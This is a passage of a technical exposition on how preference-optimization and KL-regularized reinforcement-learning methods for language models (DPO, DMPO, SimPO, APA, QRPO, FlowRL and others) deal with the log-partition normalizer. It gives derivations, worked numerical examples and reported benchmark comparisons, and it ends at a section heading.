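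An agent that shops on a website takes an action, sees the result, and acts again. Let $s_1$ be the initial instruction, $a_1$ the first action, and $s_2$ the text so far, including the website's reply. Applying the Gibbs formula at each turn gives $r(s,a)=\beta\,\ell^*(a\mid s)+\beta\log Z(s)$. Now sum over two turns and subtract the losing trajectory from the winning one:

$$\beta\big(\ell^*(a_1^w\mid s_1)+\ell^*(a_2^w\mid s_2^w)-\ell^*(a_1^l\mid s_1)-\ell^*(a_2^l\mid s_2^l)\big)+\beta\big(\log Z(s_2^w)-\log Z(s_2^l)\big).$$

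The two $\log Z(s_1)$ terms cancel because both trajectories start in the same state, but the second-turn normalizers remain. If the winner's second turn resembles the first prompt in the table and the loser's resembles the second, their log normalizers differ by $1.329-(-3.506)=4.835$. DPO would omit this difference, which on its own corresponds to a preference probability of 99.2 percent.

This derivation assumes that each turn's policy depends only on that turn's reward. If the policy plans ahead, its first-turn formula includes the value of what follows, and the second-turn normalizers cancel when the environment is deterministic. When replies are random, a term remains that depends on how much better or worse the replies in each trajectory were than expected.

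Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, change the penalty so that there is only one normalizer. Their method, DMPO, uses the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that an agent following $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. With a KL penalty on this distribution, the optimum satisfies

$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z,$$

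where $Z$ is the same for every state. A trajectory of $T$ turns with discount factor $\gamma$ accumulates $\beta\log Z\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1})$, so trajectories of different lengths still leave a remainder. DMPO divides each trajectory's total reward by the sum in parentheses, and then $\beta\log Z$ cancels.

The environment's transition probabilities are the same for both policies, so they drop out of the occupancy ratio. What remains is DPO's loss with a weight on each turn's log-ratio, counting turns from $t=0$:

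$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}.$$

With two turns and $\gamma=0.5$, the weights are 1 and 1/3.

The division changes the preference model from one in which people compare total reward to one in which they compare average reward per turn. *SDPO* (2025) criticizes this step as heuristic and instead compares segments with equal numbers of turns, for which the constants cancel directly.

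A deeper problem, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge, is that there may be no policy with the occupancy measure that the formula requires. If only the last turn earns a reward, the formula increases the time spent on good last actions but not on the earlier actions that lead to them. Shi and colleagues' three test environments all give a final reward, so DMPO is an approximation there.

The DMPO paper reports training two 7-billion-parameter models on online shopping, science experiments and household tasks, using expert trajectories as winners and the models' own flawed ones as losers. DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. Replacing DPO with DMPO raised the Llama-2 model's average reward on the shopping task from 0.641 to 0.666, but lowered it on familiar household tasks from 0.474 to 0.433.

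As the losing trajectories grew longer, DPO's performance dropped quickly while DMPO's held up. This fits the normalizer explanation, but the losing trajectories also contained repeated actions and meaningless text, and DMPO gives late turns less weight. A smaller $\gamma$, which reduces that weight further, worked best on this noisy data, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from removing the normalizer.

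### Removing the reference and dividing by length

SimPO, the reference-free method from the previous section, makes both of these changes. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, with $|y|$ the number of tokens and $m$ a fixed margin, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-m\right).$$

If the only change is to remove the reference, the derivation still holds and the normalizer cancels. This amounts to assuming a uniform reference, which turns the KL penalty into an entropy bonus and makes the Gibbs policy proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. But the objective no longer penalizes departures from the original model, so only the learning rate and the length of training limit how far the policy moves.

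Dividing by length breaks the link to $J$ because it gives each response its own effective $\beta$, equal to $\beta/|y|$. If $(\beta/|y|)\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the reward, then $\pi(y\mid x)=e^{|y|r(x,y)/\beta}$. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward would leave the Gibbs policy unchanged, but here it multiplies each response's probability by $e^{|y|c/\beta}$, which favours long responses over short ones if $c$ is positive.

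The same problem affects DPO with length-normalized log-ratios. For the Gibbs policy, their difference is

$$\frac{r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}+\beta\log Z(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\right).$$

A 200-token response with reward 2 and a 100-token response with reward 1 both have a reward per token of 0.01. With $\beta\log Z=1.329$, the last term is 0.0066, so the result of the comparison depends only on the normalizer.

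DMPO does not explain why SimPO's length normalization works, although Shi and colleagues suggest that it does. DMPO divides by a discounted number of turns because each turn contributes its own $\log Z$, but a single response has only one, however many tokens it contains. Treating each token as a turn would not reproduce SimPO either, because DMPO's weights decline over the trajectory while SimPO weights all tokens equally.

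SimPO can still perform well because users judge responses, not values of $J$. Its loss directly trains the model to make the preferred response more likely per token than the rejected one, while DPO's loss can be low when the model has only improved on a bad reference. Averaging over tokens also removes the disadvantage that long responses have when the loss sums log-probabilities.

Im and colleagues used both methods to train three models on the same preference data. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 (in percent) and the average change on seven general benchmarks (in points).

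| Model | Win rate before | DPO | SimPO | Benchmark change, DPO | Benchmark change, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 | 26.3 | −2.8 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 | 26.7 | −3.3 | +1.1 |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 | 5.2 | −1.6 | −0.7 |

On OLMo, SimPO worked best with the smallest learning rate, margin and $\beta$, which suggests that larger updates did damage.

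*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also found no overall winner when it compared DPO variants on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. When training started from base models, ORPO did best on instruction-following, reasoning and mathematics benchmarks. When it started from instruction-tuned models, DPO was strong on instruction-following and IPO on difficult reasoning tasks.

SimPO's poor result on grade-school mathematics, mentioned earlier, comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, which compared 20 DPO variants with five random seeds each. SimPO was the only variant whose difference from DPO remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though a test with only five seeds could easily miss moderate differences. IPO scored 2.6 points above DPO. KTO scored 0.7 points above it, so the large advantage over DPO that Ethayarajh and colleagues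 found for KTO on the same benchmark did not recur in this smaller model.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested KTO without a reference model, which separates the effect of removing the reference model from the effect of length normalization. Even with a new weight on good responses, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5 to 47.5 percent, while the BIG-Bench Hard score fell by only one point.

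## Replacing the normalizer by an approximation

DPO avoids the normalizer because both responses in a pair share it. Online training produces single responses, each with its own reward from a checker or a reward model. One way to use them is to fit the Gibbs policy's log-ratio directly, by least squares. Let $\mu$ be the sampler, the policy that generated the current batch, and let it also serve as the reference. (Policy mirror descent repeats this, with each new policy as the next sampler.) With $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\mu(y\mid x)$, the loss is

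$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y)-r(x,y)+c(x)\big)^2\Big],\qquad c(x)=\beta\log Z(x).$$

The loss contains no importance ratio, which makes it attractive for taking many steps on one large batch. But it needs $c(x)$, which nobody can compute exactly.

### What an error in the normalizer does

In a policy gradient, subtracting the wrong baseline adds noise but no bias. The same is true here only on the first step, while $\pi_\theta$ still equals $\mu$. Suppose a developer uses $c(x)+\varepsilon$ instead of $c(x)$. Expanding the square changes the loss by

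$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\ell_\theta(y)]+\text{const}=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\text{const}.$$

A normalizer that is too small therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from the sampler, which makes training more conservative, while one that is too large rewards the policy for moving away.

The second error can be severe. Suppose every response to a prompt has a reward of −1, so the best policy is the sampler itself and the correct $c$ is −1. With $c=0$ and $\beta=0.1$, the loss would be zero only if every response became less likely, which is impossible. A policy identical to the sampler has an average squared error of 1. A policy that puts almost all its probability on one response that the sampler produces one time in a thousand has an error of 0.003, although that response is no better than the others.

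### Setting it to a constant

The simplest choice is $Z=1$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a method called APA, which works token by token and keeps the initial model as its reference. APA replaces the reward with the advantage, which measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Advantages average zero under the policy that defines them. If they are also small compared with $\beta$, then $e^{A/\beta}\approx 1+A/\beta$, so the average of $e^{A/\beta}$ under that policy is close to 1.

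The error comes from the next term of the expansion, so $Z$ is roughly $1+\mathrm{Var}(A)/(2\beta^2)$. If $A$ has a standard deviation of 0.01 and $\beta=0.1$, this gives $Z \approx 1.005$. But if the sampler answers a prompt correctly 10 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, the advantages of whole responses are 0.9 and −0.1. The true $Z$ at $\beta=0.1$ is then about 811.

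Zhu and colleagues state a theorem that the Gibbs policy minimizes APA's loss. The theorem holds only if $Z$ is exactly 1, because otherwise the target probabilities don't sum to one and no policy can match them. In their experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters, APA earned more reward than PPO from the same amount of data. They also observed that the loss fell very slowly at their learning rate, so the policy moved too little for treating $Z$ as 1 to matter much.

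Two methods for learning from preferences, SPPO and GPO, also use constants. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, points out that the practical loss of SPPO, which fits log-ratios to win rates, sets the normalizer to 1/2, and that of GPO, which fits them to preference scores, sets it to zero. When the opponent is the sampler itself, each constant is exactly the average of the signal its method fits. The average win rate is then 1/2, and the average preference score is zero because the score changes sign when the two responses trade places.

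### The mean reward

According to *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, made the same choice for ordinary rewards when it trained Kimi K1.5 and K2 in 2025. For each prompt, it used the average reward of the sampled responses as $c(x)$.

To find out what this leaves out, average the Gibbs condition $\beta\log(\pi^*/\mu)=r-\beta\log Z$ over the sampler's responses. The left side becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*)$, so

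$$\beta\log Z(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Zhang builds a family of methods on this identity. In the three-response example, the mean reward under the reference is 1.1 and the KL divergence is 0.229, which add up to the same 1.329 as before. The mean-reward shortcut drops the KL divergence, which is never negative, so it can only make the normalizer too small, which is the cautious direction.

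The dropped term is small when $\beta$ is large, because the optimum then stays near the sampler. It is not small at the values people use. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate $p$,

$$\beta\log Z=\beta\log\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big).$$

At $p=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, this is 0.770, while the mean reward is 0.1. The table compares one full update with each normalizer at $\beta=0.1$, assuming unlimited samples and a policy that can represent any distribution.

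| Success rate before | β log Z | Success rate after, exact | Success rate after, mean reward | Chance that 16 samples contain no success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 0.996 | 0.26 | 85.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.9996 | 0.75 | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.99995 | 0.997 | 0.0015% |

The shortcut slows training most on prompts that the model usually fails, and hardly at all on those it passes half the time.

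### What the shortcut optimizes

Xu and colleagues work out the policy that minimizes the loss when $c$ is the mean reward. Let $u(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$ and let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward minus its mean. The loss would like $\log u=\Delta/\beta$ for every response, but then the probabilities would sum to more than one. Adding a multiplier $\kappa$ for that constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives

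$$\log u(y)+\kappa\,u(y)=\frac{\Delta(y)}{\beta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad u(y)=\exp\left(\frac{\Delta(y)}{\beta}-W\big(\kappa\,e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}\big)\right).$$

Here $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)e^{W(z)}=z$, and $\kappa$ takes whatever value makes the probabilities sum to one.

The exact normalizer subtracts the same number from every response's log-ratio, while the Lambert term subtracts more from responses with higher rewards. At $p=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\Delta/\beta$ is 9 for a success and −1 for a failure. The exact update subtracts 6.70 from both, leaving log-ratios of 2.30 and −7.70, so it multiplies the probability of each success by 10 and divides that of each failure by about 2,200. In the mean-reward update, where $\kappa\approx 0.94$, the Lambert term subtracts 6.99 for a success and 0.26 for a failure. This multiplies the probability of each success by about 7.5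 and divides that of each failure by about 3.5.

The combination of $\log u$ and $u$ is the one that appears in χPO, and it has the same cause. The mean-reward update exactly maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)-\frac{\kappa\beta}{2}\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu),$$

where $\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[(u(y)-1)^2]$. Nobody put the extra penalty there on purpose. Its weight also adjusts itself. For pass-or-fail rewards the weight approaches $p(1-p)/2$ as $\beta$ goes to zero, so the penalty survives even when the nominal one vanishes. A policy that always succeeds has a $\chi^2$ divergence of $(1-p)/p$ from the sampler, so at that weight it pays $(1-p)^2/2$. That is 0.405 at a success rate of 0.1 and 0.125 at 0.5, compared with a maximum reward of 1.

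### Estimating the normalizer from a group

Online methods usually sample several responses per prompt, so a developer could estimate $Z$ by averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over the group. This estimate converges to $Z$ as the group grows, but with 16 responses it can be far off, because nearly all of the sum comes from successes. If the success rate is 0.1, 18.5 percent of groups contain no successes, and for those groups the estimate of $\beta\log Z$ is 0 instead of 0.770.

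Xu and colleagues estimate the normalizer for each response from the other 15. In the same example, if none of the others succeeded, a failed response has a target log-ratio of 0, which would leave its probability unchanged. If one of the others succeeded by luck, the target is −7.29, which would make the failed response about 1,470 times less likely. With the mean reward in place of the group estimate, the same lucky success changes the target from 0 to −0.67, which would make the failed response about half as likely.

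Their error bounds also imply that the group estimate becomes reliable only when the number of responses exceeds roughly $1/p$, so it is least reliable on hard prompts and early in training.

The experiments used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt. Every method except the policy gradient on fresh samples split each batch into 16 parts and made one update on each, so the later updates used responses from a slightly older policy. The scores are percentages on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

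| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSPO | 15.52 | 11.98 | 13.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Policy gradient on fresh samples | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean reward, β = 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GSPO | 53.33 | 34.58 | 43.96 |
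| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mean reward, β = 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one importance ratio per response. Training was highly unstable and could collapse with the group-estimated normalizer, even at a much larger $\beta$, but stayed stable with the mean reward.

The gap over GRPO is limited evidence about normalizers. On the smaller model, a plain policy gradient on fresh samples closes most of it, so much of GRPO's deficit probably came from training on responses generated by an older version of the policy. On the larger model, GSPO nearly closes the gap. The mean-reward method's clearest advantage over the fresh-sample gradient is speed, since generating large batches made it about 4.6 times as fast. The scores are also noisy. On the 7B model, the mean-reward method averaged 19.58 at both $\beta=0.005$ and $\beta=0.02$, but 17.55 at $\beta=0.01$.

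The collapse of the group-estimated version is better evidence, because only the normalizer differs. But no run used the exact normalizer, so the experiment cannot show whether the mean reward trains better because its target is more cautious or because it is easier to estimate. The recorded log-ratios give some support to the first explanation. The mean-reward method lowered probabilities less, and the reduction grew as accuracy rose, as the theory predicts.

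The baseline argument from policy gradients suggests that the exact normalizer would be a poor choice early in each batch. On the first step, $r-c$ multiplies each response's gradient, and $c$ is only a baseline, so changing it leaves the expected gradient the same. In the example, the average square of this coefficient is 0.09 with the mean reward and 0.54 with the exact normalizer. Training with the exact normalizer works mostly by lowering the probability of failures, which outnumber successes nine to one.

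### A normalizer that follows the policy

It is possible to start from the mean reward and still end at the exact optimum. Zhang treats $c$ as a free number and asks which value minimizes the loss for the current policy. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$c_\theta(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

This is the earlier identity with the current policy in place of the unknown optimum. At the start of a batch, the divergence is zero, so $c_\theta$ is the mean reward. It rises as the policy moves toward the Gibbs policy, where it equals $\beta\log Z$. In the pass-or-fail example, it would rise from 0.1 to 0.770.

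With a group of responses, no separate estimate of the divergence is necessary. Compute $h_i=r_i-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_i)$ for each response and subtract the group's average. The loss is then the variance of $h$ within the group, which can also be written as a sum over pairs:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}(h_i-\bar h)^2=\frac{1}{2G^2}\sum_{i,j}(h_i-h_j)^2.$$

Each term on the right compares two responses to the same prompt, so the normalizer cancels as it does in DPO. This is the loss of REBEL, a 2024 method that fits the difference between two log-ratios to the difference between two rewards. Centering a group is therefore equivalent to comparing all its pairs, but it takes $G$ subtractions instead of a sum over $G^2$ pairs.

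When rewards are pass or fail, a drawback of pairing is that two responses with the same outcome only train the policy to change both probabilities by the same factor. At a success rate of 0.1, 82 percent of pairs are like this. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, similarly object that when both responses are better than what the model usually writes, a loss on their difference can still lower the probability of one of them. They add that such a loss allows likelihood displacement, as DPO does.

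A group of one sample gives no training signal, because subtracting its own average leaves zero. The exponential average also fails, since with one sample it returns $c=r$ and the first gradient is zero. This is a problem for agents whose episodes take minutes, because a second attempt at the same task is slow. Zhang instead applies the regression to each token, using advantages. Their mean is zero, so the normalizer that follows the policy reduces to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which a program can compute or estimate from a few extra sampled tokens. Replacing the unknown advantage with the final reward does not bias the gradient, provided the token gradients are centered under the sampler.

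This version, token-level KLPO (KL-regularized policy optimization), trains from one response per prompt. Its optimum differs from the response-level Gibbs policy, and large-scale experiments have not yet been run. It also lacks the accidental $\chi^2$ penalty. If the mean-reward method is stable because of that penalty, a more exact method could be less stable.

### Learning the normalizer

A network can learn to predict the normalizer from the prompt and generalize across prompts, so one response per prompt is enough. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) uses this approach in a method called DRO, which trains the policy and a value function jointly to minimize the squared error. Matrenok and colleagues object that the joint optimization gives up the simplicity and stability that make DPO-like methods attractive. They did not compare their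 own method with DRO, in part because DRO has no open implementation.

For pass-or-fail rewards, Zhang suggests predicting the success rate and putting it into the formula for $\beta\log Z$. Rough predictions are good enough. At $\beta=0.1$, halving the predicted rate from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers $\beta\log Z$ by only 0.07. A prediction of exactly zero would ruin the estimate, but a smooth predictor does not produce one just because 16 samples happened to fail.

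*FlowRL* (2025) brought a learned normalizer to the training of reasoning models. The method's aim is to keep a variety of good solutions instead of concentrating on one, and its loss, called trajectory balance, comes from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. In its basic form it is

$$\Big(\log Z_\phi(x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

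the same squared error as before, divided by $\beta^2$, with a network $Z_\phi$ in place of the sum.

*GFlowRL* (2026) attributes the method's failures at larger scale to the learned normalizer. For much of training, $\log Z_\phi$ behaved largely as noise, and its variance obscured the reward. Removing the normalizer network returned gradients to the size they have in GRPO and restored stability. This fits the baseline argument that, on samples from the current policy, an error in $\log Z_\phi$ cannot bias the update but can make it much noisier.

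Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Normalization*, found a use for the network's output. They replace the reference in the loss with the policy that generated the batch and show that, for pass-or-fail rewards,

$$p(x)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $p(x)$ is the sampler's success rate. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average KL term stayed below 0.004. They drop it and read $\beta\log Z_\phi$ as an estimate of how often the model solves each problem.

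A normalizer can equal the success rate, even though the exact values in the earlier example were 0.770 and 0.1. The formula contains the divergence to the current policy, not to the optimum, so its $Z$ is the value that fits the current policy best. Since the policy barely moves within a batch, that value is nearly the mean reward. Under these conditions the network learns to predict the mean reward, which the Kimi method gets by averaging rewards over a group.

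Still, it is useful to predict a problem's difficulty before generating any responses. The PACED-RL method selects the problems whose predicted success rate is closest to one half, where earlier work found that training is most efficient. It also replays correct responses to problems whose success rate the network predicted badly. On AIME, its average score for a single attempt was up to 29.1 percent higher than GRPO's and 40.0 percent higher than FlowRL's, in relative terms. These gains come from choosing and replaying examples, so they don't show that a learned normalizer improves the loss itself.

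### Choosing rewards so that the normalizer is known

The normalizer $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference, so it can be computed from the distribution of rewards alone, without knowing which responses earn them. Estimating it by sampling can be infeasible. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation 1 and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate takes about $e^{100}$ samples per prompt, or more than $10^{40}$. The average depends almost entirely on rewards too high to appear in any real sample.

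Their method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), changes the reward instead. The new reward $q(x,y)$ is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. If scores are continuous, $q$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every prompt, and

$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.770 for all prompts. A developer still has to estimate $q$ by scoring responses from the reference model, but this estimate is unbiased, and because it is an average of zeros and ones, its standard deviation is at most $0.5/\sqrt n$ with $n$ responses.

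QRPO can train on a fixed dataset of single responses. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and used validation to select the best. The first four rows of the table give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the last row gives the average share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

| Model and task | QRPO | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
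| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air data | 50.6 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air data | 44.4 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 32.7 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 26.1 |

REBEL is the most informative comparison because it uses the same reward scores, but in pairs. QRPO outperforms it in every row, but QRPO also transforms the scores, so the gain may not come from training on single responses. The transformation also changes the optimal policy, because QRPO maximizes a response's rank instead of its reward. The resulting policy resembles best-of-$N$ sampling with $N=1/\beta+1$, or 11 at $\beta=0.1$.

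The known normalizer implies that a response should gain probability only if its quantile exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.770 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.954 at $\beta=0.01$. In the Magpie-Air data, preferred responses had an average quantile of about 0.91 and rejected ones about 0.45. As predicted, preferred responses became more likely in the training runs at $\beta=0.1$, and both kinds became less likely at $\beta=0.01$ and below.

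The best chat results came from that second regime, with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003. At that value the normalizer is 0.998, almost the highest possible reward, and training lowers the probability of nearly everything in the dataset. The model improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. The exact value of $Z$ does not determine where the lost probability should go. Matrenok and colleagues advise against such small values of $\beta$ for models that must do well on many tasks.

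Tied rewards break the uniform formula. Take the pass-or-fail prompt with a success rate of 0.1. Every response scores no higher than a success, so successes have quantile 1. Failures tie with one another, so each has quantile 0.9. The formula's 0.770 is below both, and training would try to make failures 3.7 times as likely. The correct sum is

$$Z=0.9\,e^{0.9/\beta}+0.1\,e^{1/\beta},$$

which gives $\beta\log Z=0.916$ and a small decrease for failures. Matrenok and colleagues recommend such a sum, with estimated shares, when rewards take fewer than about ten values. But the quantiles have also shrunk the gap between passing and failing from 1 to 0.1, so a full update raises the success rate only from 0.1 to 0.23, compared with 0.9996 for the original reward. They leave open how noisy this version is in practice.

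## When rewards are spread over tokens and turns

So far we have treated each response as a single choice with a single score. But a language model chooses tokens one at a time, and an agent also receives output from websites, programs and other tools between its choices. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning extends the Gibbs formula to such sequences. The extension is exact for plain text, but applying the formula to whole trajectories gives the wrong policy when tools return random output.

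### Soft values

Let the state $s$ be the prompt and all the text so far, $a$ the next token, and $s'$ the state that follows. Each token may earn a reward $r(s,a)$, although in most language model training only the last one does. The soft value of a state is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),$$

with $V=0$ once the response has ended. $Q$ is the token's own reward plus the soft value of the state it leads to. The optimal policy has the Gibbs form at every token:

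$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q$ gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

If we add this up over a response, every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the total reward minus the value of the prompt remains. The value of the prompt is $\beta\log Z(x)$.

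The earlier three-response example, with $\beta=1$, illustrates this. Suppose A is one token long, while B and C share a first token and differ in the second. Under the reference policy, the shared token has probability 0.5, and B's second token then has probability 0.6. The soft value after the shared token is $\log(0.6e^2+0.4)\approx1.576$, and at the prompt it is $\log(0.5e+0.5e^{1.576})\approx1.329$, the same $\log Z$ as before. B's implicit reward of 0.671 splits into 0.247 for the first token and 0.424 for the second. The first token earns no reward of its own, so its 0.247 is just the increase in soft value from the prompt to the shared token.

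### A lottery

The intermediate values cancel only if the chosen token determines the next state. Suppose instead that an agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 1 or a lottery with a reward of 3 or −3, each equally likely. Let $\beta=1$, and suppose the reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each option.

The Gibbs formula for whole trajectories multiplies the probability of each one by $e^{r}$. This gives the lottery a value of $\log(\tfrac12e^3+\tfrac12e^{-3})\approx2.31$ and a probability of 0.79, although its average payoff is zero. Under the formula, the lottery also pays out 99.8 percent of the time once chosen, but the agent can't control the lottery's odds. An agent that plays the lottery 79 percent of the time earns 0.21 on average. It scores 0.04 on $J$ after the KL penalty, compared with 0.5 for the untrained reference.

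The correct calculation averages over outcomes before exponentiating:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right].$$

The lottery is then worth 0 and gets probability $1/(1+e)\approx0.27$. This policy scores 0.62, the highest $J$ that any policy can reach.

The error grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The trajectory formula gives the lottery a value of 0.44 when $\beta=10$ and 2.93 when $\beta=0.1$, which is almost the value of a certain win.

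### From taxi routes to causal entropy

This mistake has come up before in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) predicts the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh by giving each route a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, normalized over all routes.

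They normalized over whole routes because models that normalize at each junction can give equally good routes different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead to a destination and two of them share their first road. A model that scores each road by the best route through it gives the shared road half the probability, so the routes get 25, 25 and 50 percent. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Soft values also give each a third, because they count both routes beyond the shared road. On 7,403 test trips, the maximum-entropy model's most likely route matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 77.3 percent for the junction-by-junction model and 72.4 percent for always predicting the fastest route.

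Transitions in a road network are deterministic, since turning left always leads to the road on the left. For random transitions, the 2008 paper assumed that chance has little effect on behaviour and that the normalizer is the same for all outcomes. The resulting policy weights each action by the average exponentiated reward of the paths that follow, the calculation that gave 2.31.

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) corrected this. An agent sees an outcome only after acting, so the outcome cannot influence the choice. The paper's recursion averages the logarithm of the normalizer over the possible next states, as the formula for $Q$ above does. The 2008 and 2010 models are identical when transitions are deterministic, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

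The policy also depends on which entropy is maximized. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits a trajectory's entropy into causal entropy, which is the randomness of the agent's choices, and the randomness of the environment. Maximizing the sum rewards an agent for seeking out chance events. In the example, the lottery's coin flip would add a bonus of $\log2\approx0.69$ and raise the lottery's probability from 0.27 to 0.42. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this "bonus entropy", and maximizing only causal entropy removes it.

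### Agents with unreliable tools

A language agent faces such random outcomes when a test suite fails intermittently or a search engine returns different results for the same query. Zhang points out that the Gibbs target for whole trajectories can then give tool outputs different probabilities from their actual ones. The policy does not control those probabilities, so there may be no policy that attains the target.

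How much harm this does depends on the training method. The table compares several methods on the lottery, assuming that samples from the reference are unlimited and that training uses only the agent's own tokens.

| Training method | Probability of lottery | Expected reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imitating trajectories, each weighted by $e^{r}$ | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
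| Imitating only trajectories with reward above 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| Log-ratio regression, with $Z$ averaged over trajectories | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| DPO on comparisons of total reward | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Policy gradient on J | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The imitation methods copy lucky gambles along with good decisions. Filtering is the worst, because only a winning lottery ticket clears the threshold.

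The regression fails for a different reason. Its normalizer is too large, which pushes the policy away from the sampler. Averaging $e^{r}$ over trajectories gives $\log Z\approx1.86$, but the best attainable value is 0.62. Fitting the intercept instead gives 0.27, because least squares averages the wins and losses. Zhang's token-level regression also allows for random tool output.

A judge whose preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model on total reward prefers a gamble to the safe action 88 percent of the time when the gamble wins and 2 percent of the time when it loses. The agent's log-ratio is the same in both cases, so DPO fits the average, 45 percent. Policy gradients avoid this problem because they take an ordinary average over outcomes.

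### DPO as a token-level Q-function

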